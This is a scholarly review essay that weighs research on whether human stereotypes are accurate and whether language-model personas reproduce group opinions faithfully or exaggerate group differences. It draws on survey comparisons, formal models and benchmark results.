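The average belief of a sample is far more accurate than the beliefs of most individuals in it. For race, the average nearly always passes .50, while fewer than one in five individuals do. The claim that stereotypes are accurate is therefore much better supported for a group's average belief than for any one person's. A model trained on the writing of millions might learn something closer to the average belief, although text doesn't measure its writers' beliefs as a poll would.

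The comparison with the rest of social psychology is also too generous. Most effects in that field are measured in individuals, without the averaging that raises correlations. The correlation also depends on which items the questionnaire includes. Jussim's Nautilus article *Why Did a Major Paper Ignore Evidence About Gender Stereotypes* includes a short quiz with questions that almost everyone can answer, such as whether men or women are more likely to commit murder. A questionnaire with many differences that large will produce a high correlation even among people who know little about smaller ones.

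Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein used 34 studies of beliefs about race, ethnicity and gender to assess how accurately people judge the size of group differences. In the studies that measured how far beliefs were from the truth, at least a plurality of the consensual judgments met the cut-off that Jussim's research group uses for accuracy. The inaccurate judgments understated real differences more often than they overstated them. The study by Wolsko and colleagues, in which Colorado students understated the differences between Black and White Americans, fits this pattern.

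Beliefs about American politics have the opposite problem. People know which way each party leans on an issue, but they overstate the gap, typically by half a standard deviation or more, and the most extreme partisans overstate it most. These beliefs pass the research group's test for correlation but often fail its test for distance. The review found only American studies of political beliefs, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

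Beliefs about national character are the least accurate. Terracciano and colleagues (2005) asked people in 49 cultures to describe a typical member of their own culture, then compared the descriptions with average scores on personality inventories, which are questionnaires about a person's own traits. The descriptions and scores were almost unrelated. McCrae and colleagues (2013) repeated the comparison in 26 cultures and found similar results.

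Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008) got a very different result by using behaviour as the criterion. They found that beliefs about national character matched behavioural measures of conscientiousness well, including the accuracy of public clocks. Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein call the conflict poorly understood. One proposed explanation is that people rate themselves against their neighbours, so a punctual person in a very punctual country reports being average. The error would then be in the inventories rather than the beliefs. But the study covered only conscientiousness, so it doesn't show whether beliefs about other traits are accurate.

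The largest recent review, by the psychologists Alice Eagly and Judith Hall, concerns gender. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* that Eagly and Hall found 673 comparisons between a believed and a real difference in nearly fifty years of research. People chose the right direction in 85 percent of them, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. The average correlation was .77 for consensual beliefs and .54 for individuals' beliefs. Accuracy was somewhat lower when Eagly and Hall considered only the size of the differences.

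Their breakdown by subject helps explain why earlier studies had conflicting findings on whether people exaggerate group differences. People understated gender differences in cognitive abilities, occupations and academic performance, but overstated them in personality, behaviour and social attitudes. Most persona studies cover attitudes, where people tend to exaggerate.

Some stereotypes even get the direction of a group difference wrong. *Tears or Fears*, a study of film preferences, describes earlier research in which university students thought men got better grades than women in "masculine" majors, although the women's grades were higher.

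### The objection that stereotypes are not percentages

Many psychologists remain unconvinced that stereotypes are accurate. Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein looked at eleven recent books, mostly textbooks, and found only two that explicitly acknowledged strong evidence of accuracy. They read this as neglect of the data, but some critics know the data and think it measures the wrong thing.

The psychologists Bian and Cimpian make that argument from research on generics, which are unquantified sentences such as "Asians are good at math". They contrast generics with statistical beliefs, such as an estimate that 40 percent of a group has a trait. People do not seem to judge generics by how common the trait is. Most people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", though fewer than 1 percent of mosquitoes do, and reject "books are paperbacks", though most books are. More people would agree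 that Asians are good at math than that Asians are right-handed, even though they know right-handedness is more common.

Generics can also mislead people who hear them. In the experiments that Bian and Cimpian describe, people accepted a generic about an unfamiliar category on little evidence. But when they heard the generic first, most assumed that over 90 percent of the category had the trait. Counterexamples don't easily change such beliefs. Four-year-olds who heard that "pagons", an invented category, are friendly still expected new pagons to be friendly after seeing one that was not.

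Either way, defending the accuracy of stereotypes is difficult. If stereotypes are generics, good percentage estimates do not show that they are accurate. If they are instead statistical beliefs, they may well be accurate, but people may not use them much. To support this last claim, Bian and Cimpian cite an experiment by Khemlani and colleagues (2012) on what people expect of an unfamiliar member of a category. Agreement with the generic predicted these expectations better than percentage estimates did, with an effect 53 percent larger.

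Jussim replied in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. He objects that Bian and Cimpian have no data on how many stereotypes are generic, or on what people mean by them. Someone can agree that "Alaska is cold" without thinking that every day there is cold, and Juneau often reaches 70 degrees Fahrenheit. Jussim calls the mistake the "processistic fallacy", which means identifying a mental process that could cause errors and assuming that it does, without measuring them. He adds that if people had little statistical knowledge of groups, their estimates would be unrelated to reality, but the studies show that they are related.

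That last argument does not refute Bian and Cimpian, because they grant that people can often report the right percentages but doubt that people use them. Jussim's demand for data is still reasonable, and the experiment by Khemlani and colleagues only partly meets it, since percentage estimates also helped to predict what people expected.

More recent work suggests that generics are more closely tied to statistics than Bian and Cimpian allow. In *Why boys cry and don't cry*, Hoorens, Hermans and Bruckmüller (2026) argue that people judge a factual generic by asking whether the trait is more common in the group than in some other group. (Other generics are rules, as when "boys don't cry" means that boys shouldn't.) On this account, accepting a generic can be a sound judgment about the direction of a difference, even though the generic doesn't state how large the difference is.

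The philosopher Stegenga (2024), in *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes*, describes how an accurate belief about a group can become exaggerated when one person tells it to another. A speaker says that a group has a trait, meaning only that the trait is more common there than elsewhere. The listener takes this to mean that most members have it, and so forms an exaggerated belief even though neither person has misread any data.

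People who could fairly estimate how many rural voters are conservative will more often just write that rural voters are conservative. A language model that learns from such sentences, like a person who hears them, learns which way a group differs from others but gets few clues about by how much. The training text also includes polls and census tables, so this is a reason to suspect that models exaggerate group differences, but not proof that they do.

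### The objection that the criteria are poor

Accuracy scores depend on the data used to check the stereotype, and those data often come from people describing themselves. If those people have absorbed the stereotype, a false belief can look true. For example, *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) cites experiments in which both men and women underestimated women's ability at simple maths tasks, even after the researchers accounted for past performance. Someone who believed that women are much worse than men at maths would therefore seem more accurate if the belief were checked against women's self-ratings than against their test scores.

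Defenders can answer that many of the studies use census figures, school records or pooled test results, and that badly matched criteria usually make people look less accurate. In the review by Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein, 96 percent of consensual correlations for miscellaneous groups exceeded .50 with well-matched samples, but only 50 percent did with haphazard ones. This is a good answer to worries about careless sampling, but it doesn't help when the belief and the criterion share the same bias, because the shared error then counts as agreement.

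Even good data may not give a single figure for the real difference between groups. Eagly and Revelle (2022) show that the size of the difference between women and men depends on whether researchers consider traits one at a time or together. Suppose two groups differ by a small amount, 0.3 standard deviations, on each of nine unrelated traits. If researchers add the nine standardized scores, the groups differ by 2.7 on the total. The total has a standard deviation of 3 within each group, so the difference is 0.9 standard deviations. A person who thinks the groups are very different overall might be exaggerating the difference on every trait, or might be judging the total accurately.

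A deeper objection is that the data describe a group under particular social conditions, while stereotypes often contain a claim about what the group is like by nature. Stegenga gives the example "Russians vote for a person whose first name is Vladimir". This matches the election results, but Russians have no deep disposition to vote for Vladimirs. He argues that such statements need support from more lasting facts about the group, and that matching beliefs to social statistics is therefore "only half the story".

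Eagly's own recent work gives this objection some support, though she stresses that the beliefs reflect reality. A cross-national study she co-wrote, described in Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026), found that the belief that women are the kinder and more caring sex was stronger in countries where women were more concentrated in fields such as teaching. People seem to infer what each sex is like from the jobs they see women and men do. That inference may be wrong even if they are right about who does which job. Christa Nater, another of the researchers, concludes in the University of Bern's *Gender stereotypes reflect what women and men do in their society* that campaigns against gender stereotypes will probably fail unless the positions of women and men become more equal.

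The reply is that an estimate can be accurate without an explanation. Someone can know how few engineers are women and have no view, or a mistaken one, about why. This is correct, but it limits the case for accuracy, since the studies test only people's estimates, not their explanations. The limit matters less for opinion polls, because the share of retired people who support a policy is a fact about their present opinions, whatever produced them. The objection applies again if a model also tries to explain why retired people's opinions differ from those of other groups.

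### The objection that averages mislead about individuals

Another common complaint is that a stereotype can't be accurate because many members of the group don't fit it. Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein answer that this confuses claims about a group with claims about its individual members. The belief that Alaska is colder than Massachusetts, for example, is about average temperatures, so the way to test it is to compare averages, not Juneau and Boston on a single January day.

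This is a conclusive defence of the belief, but it doesn't show how well the belief predicts what a particular person is like. Even a substantial difference between groups helps little with that. If two groups differ by half a standard deviation and scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the higher group will outscore a randomly chosen member of the lower group about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ.

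The evidence mostly contradicts another of the critics' suspicions, that people apply stereotypes regardless of what they know about an individual. In studies where people have clear, relevant information about the person they are judging, that information has an average effect of about .70 on the correlation scale, while the stereotype's effect averages no more than .10. The stereotype's effect rises to about .25 when people know nothing else about the person. A digital twin also receives both a group label and a record of the individual, so human judgment is a fairly high standard for it to meet.

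Whether stereotypes improve such judgments is much less clear. In a study of student houses with "hippie" and "preppy" reputations, people predicted the residents' behaviour and preferences better when they relied on the reputation. In another study, conservatives were more willing than liberals to apply stereotypes of gay men. They judged the men who fitted the stereotype more accurately than liberals did, but were less accurate about the men who did not. Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein accept that there are too few studies to draw a general conclusion. Whether it is fair to judge people this way, even from a true average, is a separate moral question.

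### Why a true difference grows

The economist Bordalo and colleagues propose an explanation for how people can start from true information and still exaggerate. They build on psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's representativeness heuristic. In their account, when people think about a group, they first recall the traits that distinguish it from other groups, even if those traits are uncommon, and then give them too much weight.

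To make this exact, let $p_G(t)$ be the share of group $G$ with trait $t$, and $p_C(t)$ the share in a comparison group. The trait is representative of $G$ to the extent that the ratio $R(t)=p_G(t)/p_C(t)$ is high. In one version of the theory, the share that people believe in is

$$\tilde p_G(t)=\frac{p_G(t)\,R(t)^{\rho}}{\sum_s p_G(s)\,R(s)^{\rho}}$$

The sum runs over all possible traits, such as all age brackets, so that the believed shares add up to 100 percent. The parameter $\rho$ sets the strength of the distortion, and when it is 0, the believed shares equal the true ones.

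The paper's main example is the belief that Florida is full of old people. The first three columns of figures below come from census data reported by Bordalo and colleagues, and the last applies the formula with $\rho=1$, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Age | Florida | United States | Ratio | Believed share in Florida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 0.89 | 21.0% |
| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 0.94 | 29.3% |
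| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 1.02 | 27.1% |
| 65 and over | 17.4% | 13.1% | 1.33 | 22.6% |

People over 65 are the smallest of the four age groups in Florida, but they are the most distinctive, so their believed share rises from 17.4 to 22.6 percent. When people think about the United States with Florida as the comparison, the believed share of over-65s in the country falls from 13.1 to 9.7 percent. A real gap of 4.3 points becomes a believed gap of 12.9, an exaggeration ratio of 3, though people are still right that Florida has the larger share. If the two populations had identical age distributions, every ratio would be 1 and the formula would return the true shares, so this process can exaggerate a difference but can't create one.

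The theory also predicts that beliefs about a group will change depending on which group it is compared with. The Irish seem red-haired compared with other Europeans, but compared with the Scots, they are more likely to be stereotyped as Catholic.

Bordalo and colleagues tested this prediction with cartoons to keep participants' existing prejudices from interfering. Participants looked for 15 seconds at 25 girls, 13 in purple T-shirts and 12 in green, next to 25 boys. Some participants saw boys with the same mix of colours. Others saw boys in purple and blue, which made green distinctive of the girls and blue distinctive of the boys. When the less common colour in a group was distinctive, 46 percent of participants wrongly named it as the group's most common colour, compared with 35 percent when it was not. The effect went in the predicted direction in five of six samples with designs of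 this kind.

The economists also reanalysed two surveys of American political beliefs. People exaggerated the differences between the parties, and how much they exaggerated varied with how representative the positions were, as the theory predicts. This fits well with the political studies in the earlier review.

The theory explains beliefs about race and gender less well, because people often understate those differences. Bordalo and colleagues use it to explain beliefs about women and mathematics. On the 2013 SAT, an American university entrance test, men averaged 531 points in mathematics and women 499, but men were twice as likely to get a perfect score. The theory implies that people judge men in general by the rare top scorers and so overestimate the difference between men and women. Yet Eagly and Hall found that people tend to understate gender differences in cognitive abilities taken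 as a whole.

Something else must be leading people to understate group differences. Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein suggest that people who want to be egalitarian may play down real differences, a hypothesis they leave for future research. Uncertainty alone could also have this effect, since Cronbach's algebra shows that cautious guesses keep an unsure judge's errors small. Neither explanation would do much to stop committed partisans from exaggerating, because they are seldom unsure that the other party is different and have no wish to play down the difference.

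## The view that models hold accurate knowledge of groups

The optimistic view of persona conditioning is based on the training text, which contains polls and census tables but also millions of people explaining what they think and what kind of person they are. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) gives the example of a statement that opens with "I am a conservative Republican and I believe", which tends to continue differently from one by a liberal Democrat. A program that predicts the next word has to learn that difference. A persona prompt should then reproduce the patterns in a group's writing, and the simulated groups should differ roughly as the real ones do.

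### From vote choice to interviews

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) used the term algorithmic fidelity for the degree to which the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in real groups. They gave GPT-3 short profiles of participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had it predict each person's vote. According to *AI-generated survey data*, a review of the field, the simulated votes correlated with the reported ones at .90 to .94 across three elections. But the profiles included party and ideology, which nearly determine how most Americans vote. The method failed for independents, whose party affiliation doesn't indicate how they vote.

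Later, harder tests found errors in how models link people's traits and opinions. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT personas rate their feelings towards various groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but 48 percent of the regression coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data. A regression coefficient estimates how much a trait such as age shifts an answer when other traits stay the same. Algorithmic fidelity is about these links between background and attitude. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The personas' opinions on the 52 items compared were much more tightly linked to one another than real people's are.

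Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave the model more information about each person. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each. A model acting as each person's "agent" then received the transcript and answered surveys as that person. The participants took the same surveys twice, two weeks apart, because people do not always repeat their own answers. An agent's score is the percentage of a participant's answers it matched, divided by the percentage the participant repeated. If a participant repeated 80 percent of the answers and the agent matched 68 percent, the score would be .85.

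That was the average score on the General Social Survey. Agents given only demographic facts scored .71, and agents given a short persona description scored .70. *Position* (2025), a paper defending simulation as a research method, lists the interview agents among the most compelling results so far.

The interviews are weaker evidence about groups than the .85 suggests, because they added individuating information that people gave about themselves. The .71 is the score that reflects knowledge of groups, and giving everyone the most popular answer would earn part of that too. The same review describes 19 preregistered studies in which digital twins' answers correlated with those of the real people at only .20 on average. Some of the contrast probably comes from the measures, since a match rate, unlike a correlation across people, gives credit for popular answers. Morris, Leff and Enns, in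 *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, found that adding voter turnout and a measure of attitudes to the profiles did not reliably improve accuracy. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (2026), the same researchers tested popular industry approaches in four experiments and concluded that none produced twins that could replace real people.

### Forecasting opinion on a new disease

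Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans provide better evidence for the optimistic view. They used GPT-3 to estimate how American liberals and conservatives of 2019 would have reacted to the COVID-19 pandemic. The model's training text ended in October 2019, shortly before COVID-19 appeared, so it could not have included polls about lockdowns or vaccine mandates.

Each prompt began with a speaker identifying as either a strong liberal and lifelong Democrat who had voted for Hillary Clinton or a conservative counterpart who had voted for Donald Trump. It then explained that a new coronavirus had caused a pandemic and introduced one of 49 issues, such as whether face masks should be mandatory. It ended mid-sentence with words like "I believe this is a", and GPT-3 completed the sentence. Variations in wording brought the total to 179 questions, and the researchers ran each one 500 times per side. Software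 then scored whether each completion was closer in meaning to, for example, "good idea" or "bad idea". The researchers counted a forecast as correct if the simulated liberals and conservatives differed in the same direction as those in real surveys from the pandemic.

The forecasts were correct in 84 percent of cases. This accuracy was not guaranteed, because psychologists had linked conservatism to fear of threats and contamination, and Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014. In the wrong forecasts, GPT-3's conservatives were more afraid of the virus than its liberals, and more in favour of requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in restaurants. When the researchers had the model justify its answers about fear, some liberal personas were calm because they trusted the government and scientists to handle the virus.

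As a check, the researchers ran 37 questions on familiar issues such as abortion and gun control. For 35 of them, most wordings produced the correct direction. Accuracy therefore seems to have fallen only modestly on the new topic, although the two figures measure slightly different things.

The 49 issues are not independent tests, however, because anyone who guessed in 2019 that liberals would favour caution would have got nearly all of them right. The study also scored only the direction of each difference, so the predicted gaps could have been far too large or too small. The prompts describe committed partisans, whose opinions appear in a great deal of text. Retired people and part-time workers rarely argue as members of those groups, so success with partisans is little reason to expect success with them.

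### Knowing a distribution and enacting it

Many studies find that personas answer badly. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that personas tend to exaggerate group differences. Defenders of the optimistic view reply that the model contains accurate information about groups, but that having it answer in character, one respondent at a time, is a bad way to extract that information.

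Suppose 60 percent of Republicans favour some policy and the model's information about this is correct. If it picks the more likely option every time it answers as a Republican, a thousand runs will show 100 percent support. It might still answer 60 percent if asked directly what share of Republicans favour the policy.

In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026), about 22 percent of real Americans reported a visit to an emergency room, but no simulated American did with two of the five models tested. The problem went away when each persona gave a probability for every option instead of ticking the ones that applied. In eight comparisons on American questions, this change reduced the average error by 4.5 to 7.3 points. On a German question that allowed only two choices, two of three models did worse with probabilities, because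 the probabilities added up to six or seven choices per person.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, made the most direct comparison between how well a model can describe a group's opinions and how well it can simulate them. They asked five models for the opinions of groups such as Democrats, Republicans, women and Black Americans, and collected the answers in three ways. They had the models state the group's distribution directly ("A: 25%, B: 20%" and so on) and, separately, write a sequence of 30 answers as if sampling 30 members. Where possible, they also recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option as its next word. The error is half the total difference between the model's shares and the real ones, so 0 is perfect.

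| Model | States the distribution | Writes out 30 answers | Next-word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | .226 | .325 | – |
| GPT-4 | .229 | .278 | .550 |
| Llama 3 70B | .244 | .328 | .495 |
| GPT-3.5 | .291 | .318 | .455 |

The next-word probabilities had a larger error than a guess that all options are equally popular, which has an error of .363. They were usually concentrated on one or two options. The researchers call the difference between the first two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Writing out answers raised the error by 9 to 44 percent across the models they tested. Some of that increase is unavoidable, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution would have an error of .115.

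A simpler experiment shows that a model can fail to simulate a distribution even when it has the correct odds. The researchers told a model exactly how often a biased coin came up heads, then had it simulate a flip. Its next-word probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated odds, although it could repeat the number and write a sequence of 30 flips that roughly fitted it. Meister and colleagues therefore suggest having the model state a distribution, then using ordinary software to draw respondents from it.

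Newer models show the same pattern. *When Synthetic Users Fail* measures error as a divergence, where 0 means the simulated and real distributions are identical. On the General Social Survey, asking for a distribution gave divergences of 0.011 to 0.023, while asking for single answers gave 0.056 to 0.090. The difference was larger on the World Values Survey, at about 0.04 compared with 0.23 to 0.38.

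The survey platform Prolific took the comparison furthest. It surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer topics, then tried to reproduce the results with a model. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that simulating the participants one by one from their demographics produced roughly three times the error of asking the model directly for the overall distribution. Using interview transcripts halved the loss of variety but still did not beat the direct question. Having each persona give probabilities instead of one answer cut the error by 35 to 48 percent. If that reduction applies to the tripled error, the result would still have one and a half to two times the error of the direct question.

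The method that was worst at reproducing the distribution of answers was among the best at identifying the most popular one. This can happen because, as with the invented Republicans above, an answer chosen by 60 percent of real people is still the most popular when 100 percent of simulated people choose it.

Prolific recruits human survey participants and has a commercial interest in simulations failing. But Doudkin, who works for a company that makes synthetic panels, found much the same. Across nine comparisons, asking the model directly about the whole population gave an average error of 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 for the answers that personas ticked, and asking directly was more accurate in all nine. When personas gave probabilities instead, adjusted to fit the question's limit on choices, the average error was 5.3 points, slightly lower than for asking directly.

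These results support the reply, but mostly for populations, not groups. Prolific's direct question produced one distribution for everybody, so a model could answer it perfectly without any information about how students differ from retired people. The same is true of Doudkin's population question.

The study by Meister and colleagues comes closer, because it names groups and uses political questions on which they disagree. Adding the group to the prompt reduced the error on those questions, so the models had at least some information about the groups. Across American political opinions and book preferences, GPT-4's stated distributions had an error of .204, compared with .250 for human volunteers on the same task. The researchers do not find this very reassuring, since people are known to be poor judges of what the other party thinks.

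The models also did worse when the link to politics was less obvious. When asked how likely Democrats were to read various books, they put the share of "very likely" answers at 25 percent, when the real figure was 12, and the share of "very unlikely" answers at 13 percent, when it was 33. Showing a model the group's real answers to five similar questions reduced the error for every model except GPT-3.5. Those answers should not have helped so much if the models already had all the information and only failed to express it.

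Stated distributions are also limited because they describe one question at a time and don't show which answers go together in the same person. A researcher can use them to make a bar chart of Republican opinion, but not to learn whether the Republicans who oppose a forest reserve also oppose a carbon tax. A novelist who needs a believable rancher also has to know which views one person would hold together.

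### Training on survey distributions

If the problem lies in expression, further training might fix it. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Here each example consists of a group, a survey question and the shares of the group that chose each answer. The training compares those shares, $h_{gq}(a)$ for answer $a$ by group $g$ to question $q$, with the model's next-word probabilities, $p_{gq}(a)$, and adjusts the model to reduce the loss

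$$L=\sum_{g,q}\sum_a h_{gq}(a)\,\ln\frac{h_{gq}(a)}{p_{gq}(a)}$$

The loss is 0 only if the model's probabilities match the real shares everywhere. For a group that splits 60 to 40, a model that puts 90 percent on the majority answer has a loss of about 0.31, while one that puts 65 percent on it has a loss of about 0.005. The training therefore penalizes a model for treating a divided group as nearly unanimous. If it works, randomly drawn answers will follow the group's distribution, which closes the gap between the model's knowledge of the group and its answers in persona.

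The review *AI-generated survey data* covers several attempts to fine-tune models on survey data. Cao and colleagues (2025) used the World Values Survey. Their models did 34 percent better than models without the extra training on a measure of agreement with the real distributions, but the predictions were still less varied than real answers. Suh and colleagues (2025) used American opinion surveys and found that the improvement extended to groups and topics that were not in the training data.

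Kim and Lee (2024) predicted individuals' answers instead of distributions. Their score is the chance that the model ranks a random person who gave a particular answer above a random person who did not, so guessing scores .50. The model scored .87 on questions in the training data but only .73 on questions that nobody had asked before.

Lower error after fine-tuning does not prove that the model already had accurate knowledge of groups. The model may have learned new facts from the surveys, or it may have learned only that people disagree more than its answers implied, which would lower the error on almost any question for almost any group. To rule out the second possibility, a study would have to check whether the predicted gaps between groups also became more accurate.

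### Knowledge or recall

A model trained on many polls may only be repeating their results. That is still knowledge in one sense, as it would be for a person who had memorised the census. But researchers mostly want to simulate answers to questions nobody has polled, and memorised results don't help with those.

Models seem to succeed mainly on familiar questions. In their report on synthetic samples, Morris and colleagues compared simulated answers with a survey of 1,500 American adults. The models came close on the most common poll questions but failed for subgroups and on most new questions. Using GPT-5 did not reliably help. In Chile, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, found accuracy above 90 percent on questions about trust in institutions, a standard polling topic, but uneven results elsewhere. Their survey dates from 2024, so the models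 may have relied on older polls with the same questions.

Doudkin tested recall more directly. Because the national results were public, he calculated unpublished results for three narrow groups, each defined by four traits. Assuming that each group answered like the country as a whole gave an average error of 7 points. Neither the personas nor asking the model directly about the group, which has been proposed as an alternative to simulating its members, did better than that, although three groups are very few. A looser analysis of thirty groups suggested that the models' answers partly reflected which groups would score higher, but got the levels wrong.

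A much larger study reached a similar result for personas. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models against ten American and Canadian surveys on seven topics. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. That benchmark is a little unfair because it starts from the true average. A model that reproduced the gaps between groups perfectly could still be less accurate than the benchmark if its overall level was wrong. But Ratto also found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differ most, and an error in the overall level can't explain that.

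Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) argue in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* that earlier successes, including the COVID-19 forecasts, may depend on subjects where each group's position is already culturally settled, and that some may depend on test data that leaked into training. They tested models on inkblots and abstract art, which have no settled meaning. Even after fine-tuning, the models predicted stark group differences that real people did not show. The researchers used two small models and told them that research had found group differences, which encourages exaggeration. But the human participants read the same instructions and exaggerated much less.

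Kozlowski and colleagues' forecasts cannot be recall of pandemic polls, because there were none. The forecasts can still fit Zhao and colleagues' explanation, because Americans had argued for decades about government mandates and personal freedom, and a model that had learned those arguments only had to treat a mask mandate as another case.

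## The view that personas are exaggerated portraits of groups

Many critics of persona conditioning accept that language models have learned something true about how groups differ. They object that the personas are caricatures, which exaggerate the differences between groups or understate the variation within them. Studies that report caricature often test for only one of these errors, and one of the best-known studies tests for neither.

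### Caricature in open-ended text

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) examines caricature in written answers, which give no percentages to compare with a poll. In one example, GPT-4 comments on computers and electronics. It writes about computers when answering as "a person", but mostly about identity when answering as a nonbinary person. Together, the answers from the nonbinary persona portray nonbinary people almost solely as LGBTQ+ activists.

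Their definition adapts Perkins's 1975 account of caricature. A caricature must exaggerate features that set its subject apart, so that people can still recognise who it is. Cheng and colleagues call the recognisable part individuation. (This has little to do with individuating information, because the reader recognises the group and not a particular person.) A simulated answer is a caricature to the extent that the group's defining characteristics displace a response to the question.

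To measure this, the researchers generate three sets of 100 texts each. For the example above, the sets simulate a nonbinary person discussing computers, "a person" discussing computers, and a nonbinary person given no topic. Software turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. To test for individuation, the researchers train a classifier on 80 percent of the first two sets and check whether it can tell the remaining texts apart. If it does no better than chance, the persona made no detectable difference, so the text can't be a caricature and the procedure stops.

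The test for exaggeration uses the third set. The researchers find the words that are significantly more common when the model has a persona but no topic, and the words that are more common when it has a topic but no persona. These two lists define the ends of a line, with the persona at one end and the topic at the other. Each set of texts gets an average position $c$ on that line, and the exaggeration score is

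$$\frac{c_{\text{persona and topic}}-c_{\text{topic only}}}{c_{\text{persona only}}-c_{\text{topic only}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the persona stays as close to the topic as an unspecified person does, and a score of 1 means that the question about computers made no difference to its answer.

In simulated forum posts and interviews, GPT-4 caricatured political groups and marginalised racial and ethnic groups the most. It also caricatured more when the topic was general and uncontroversial. A likely reason is that a broad topic such as computers gives the model little to respond to, so it bases most of the content on the persona's label. A question about a specific dispute at least requires an opinion on that dispute.

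Cheng and colleagues deliberately left real people out of all these steps. Checking simulations against existing surveys can only test behaviour that researchers already know about, and the model may have memorised the surveys. Asking people whether a text is believable is no better, because people find stereotypes more believable for groups they seldom meet.

The method cannot show that a distinctive portrait is false. Real nonbinary people might also mention their identity more often than others do when they write about technology. If they do, part of the score reflects an accurate difference, and the calculation cannot determine how large that part is. The "person" used for comparison is not neutral either. *CoMPosT* cites evidence that models tend to default to Western, white and masculine perspectives, so a persona that resembles this default will score low even if it is a poor portrait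 of its group. The method therefore measures how strongly a label shapes a text. Finding out whether gaps are too large or the spread is too small would require a comparison with real people.

Written answers can still misrepresent a group in a way that surveys easily miss. *Directionality and Representativeness Are Differentiable Components of Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) distinguishes the direction of a stereotype from its representativeness. Direction is whether a model associates a group with, for example, competence or incompetence. Representativeness is how much of what the model says about the group concerns competence. (Bordalo and colleagues use the word differently, for traits that are more common in a group than elsewhere.) A model might describe both engineers and nurses as competent, but write almost entirely about competence when describing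 engineers and mostly about warmth when describing nurses.

Nicolas and Caliskan examined ChatGPT and a smaller language model on a large set of American social categories and found that direction and representativeness were separate properties. An audit that checks only direction would miss a portrait that is lopsided even though each sentence is correct. For example, everything GPT-4 writes about nonbinary people and activism could be true of many of them while the portrait leaves out their opinions about laptops. A survey question hides this problem because it fixes the topic in advance. Their study compares models with human stereotypes rather than with the groups themselves, so it does not measure the size of gaps or the spread within groups.

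### Survey answers checked against real people

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues, was an early comparison of ChatGPT personas with survey data. The personas' ratings varied less than real people's, but their averages were close to the real ones, so a researcher who checked only the averages would have found little wrong.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* makes the most detailed case that personas are caricatures. In it, Chen, Zhu and Zheng tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models, one small and one large. They used ten questions from the General Social Survey, on subjects such as happiness, abortion and gun permits, and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. Each prompt contained a real respondent's demographic profile. American profiles included political views and party as well as age, sex,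 race, education and region. One version of the prompt asked for a single answer, and another asked for the probability of every option.

Their stereotyping index is the share of variance that a group characteristic explains in the model's answers, minus the share it explains in real people's answers. An index of 0.10 means the characteristic accounts for 10 percentage points more of the variation in the model's answers than in people's. The table gives the median index across all the combinations of question and characteristic they scored.

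| Model | US survey, single answers | US survey, probabilities | World survey, single answers | World survey, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.048 | 0.059 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.081 | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.103 |
| Llama 8B | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 | – |
| Llama 70B | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.054 |

The missing figure is for a model that gave unusable replies 85 percent of the time. Llama 8B also failed on 57 percent of the American probability prompts, and Haiku on 40 percent of the international ones. Every figure is positive, and the larger model in each family is never less stereotyped than the smaller one. This comparison only covers models up to Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed, but it gives no reason to expect that scale alone will fix the problem.

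Some questions are far more extreme than these medians. Political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in whether real Americans think men should earn and women should look after the home, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the models' answers. On confidence in banks, the figure rises from 1.5 percent among real Americans to as much as 67 percent in the models. In all seven political categories, from the most liberal to the most conservative, between 13 and 24 percent of real Americans have "a great deal" of confidence in banks. Anyone who relied on the simulation would conclude that trust in banks is a partisan issue.

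Besides the index, the study reports the gap between the highest and lowest groups for each characteristic. Sonnet's gaps were typically 2.3 times the real ones on the American survey and 2.5 times on the international one, and the medians for all four models ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 times. In one case, real people with different levels of education differed by under 5 points on whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, while Sonnet's personas differed by 74 points.

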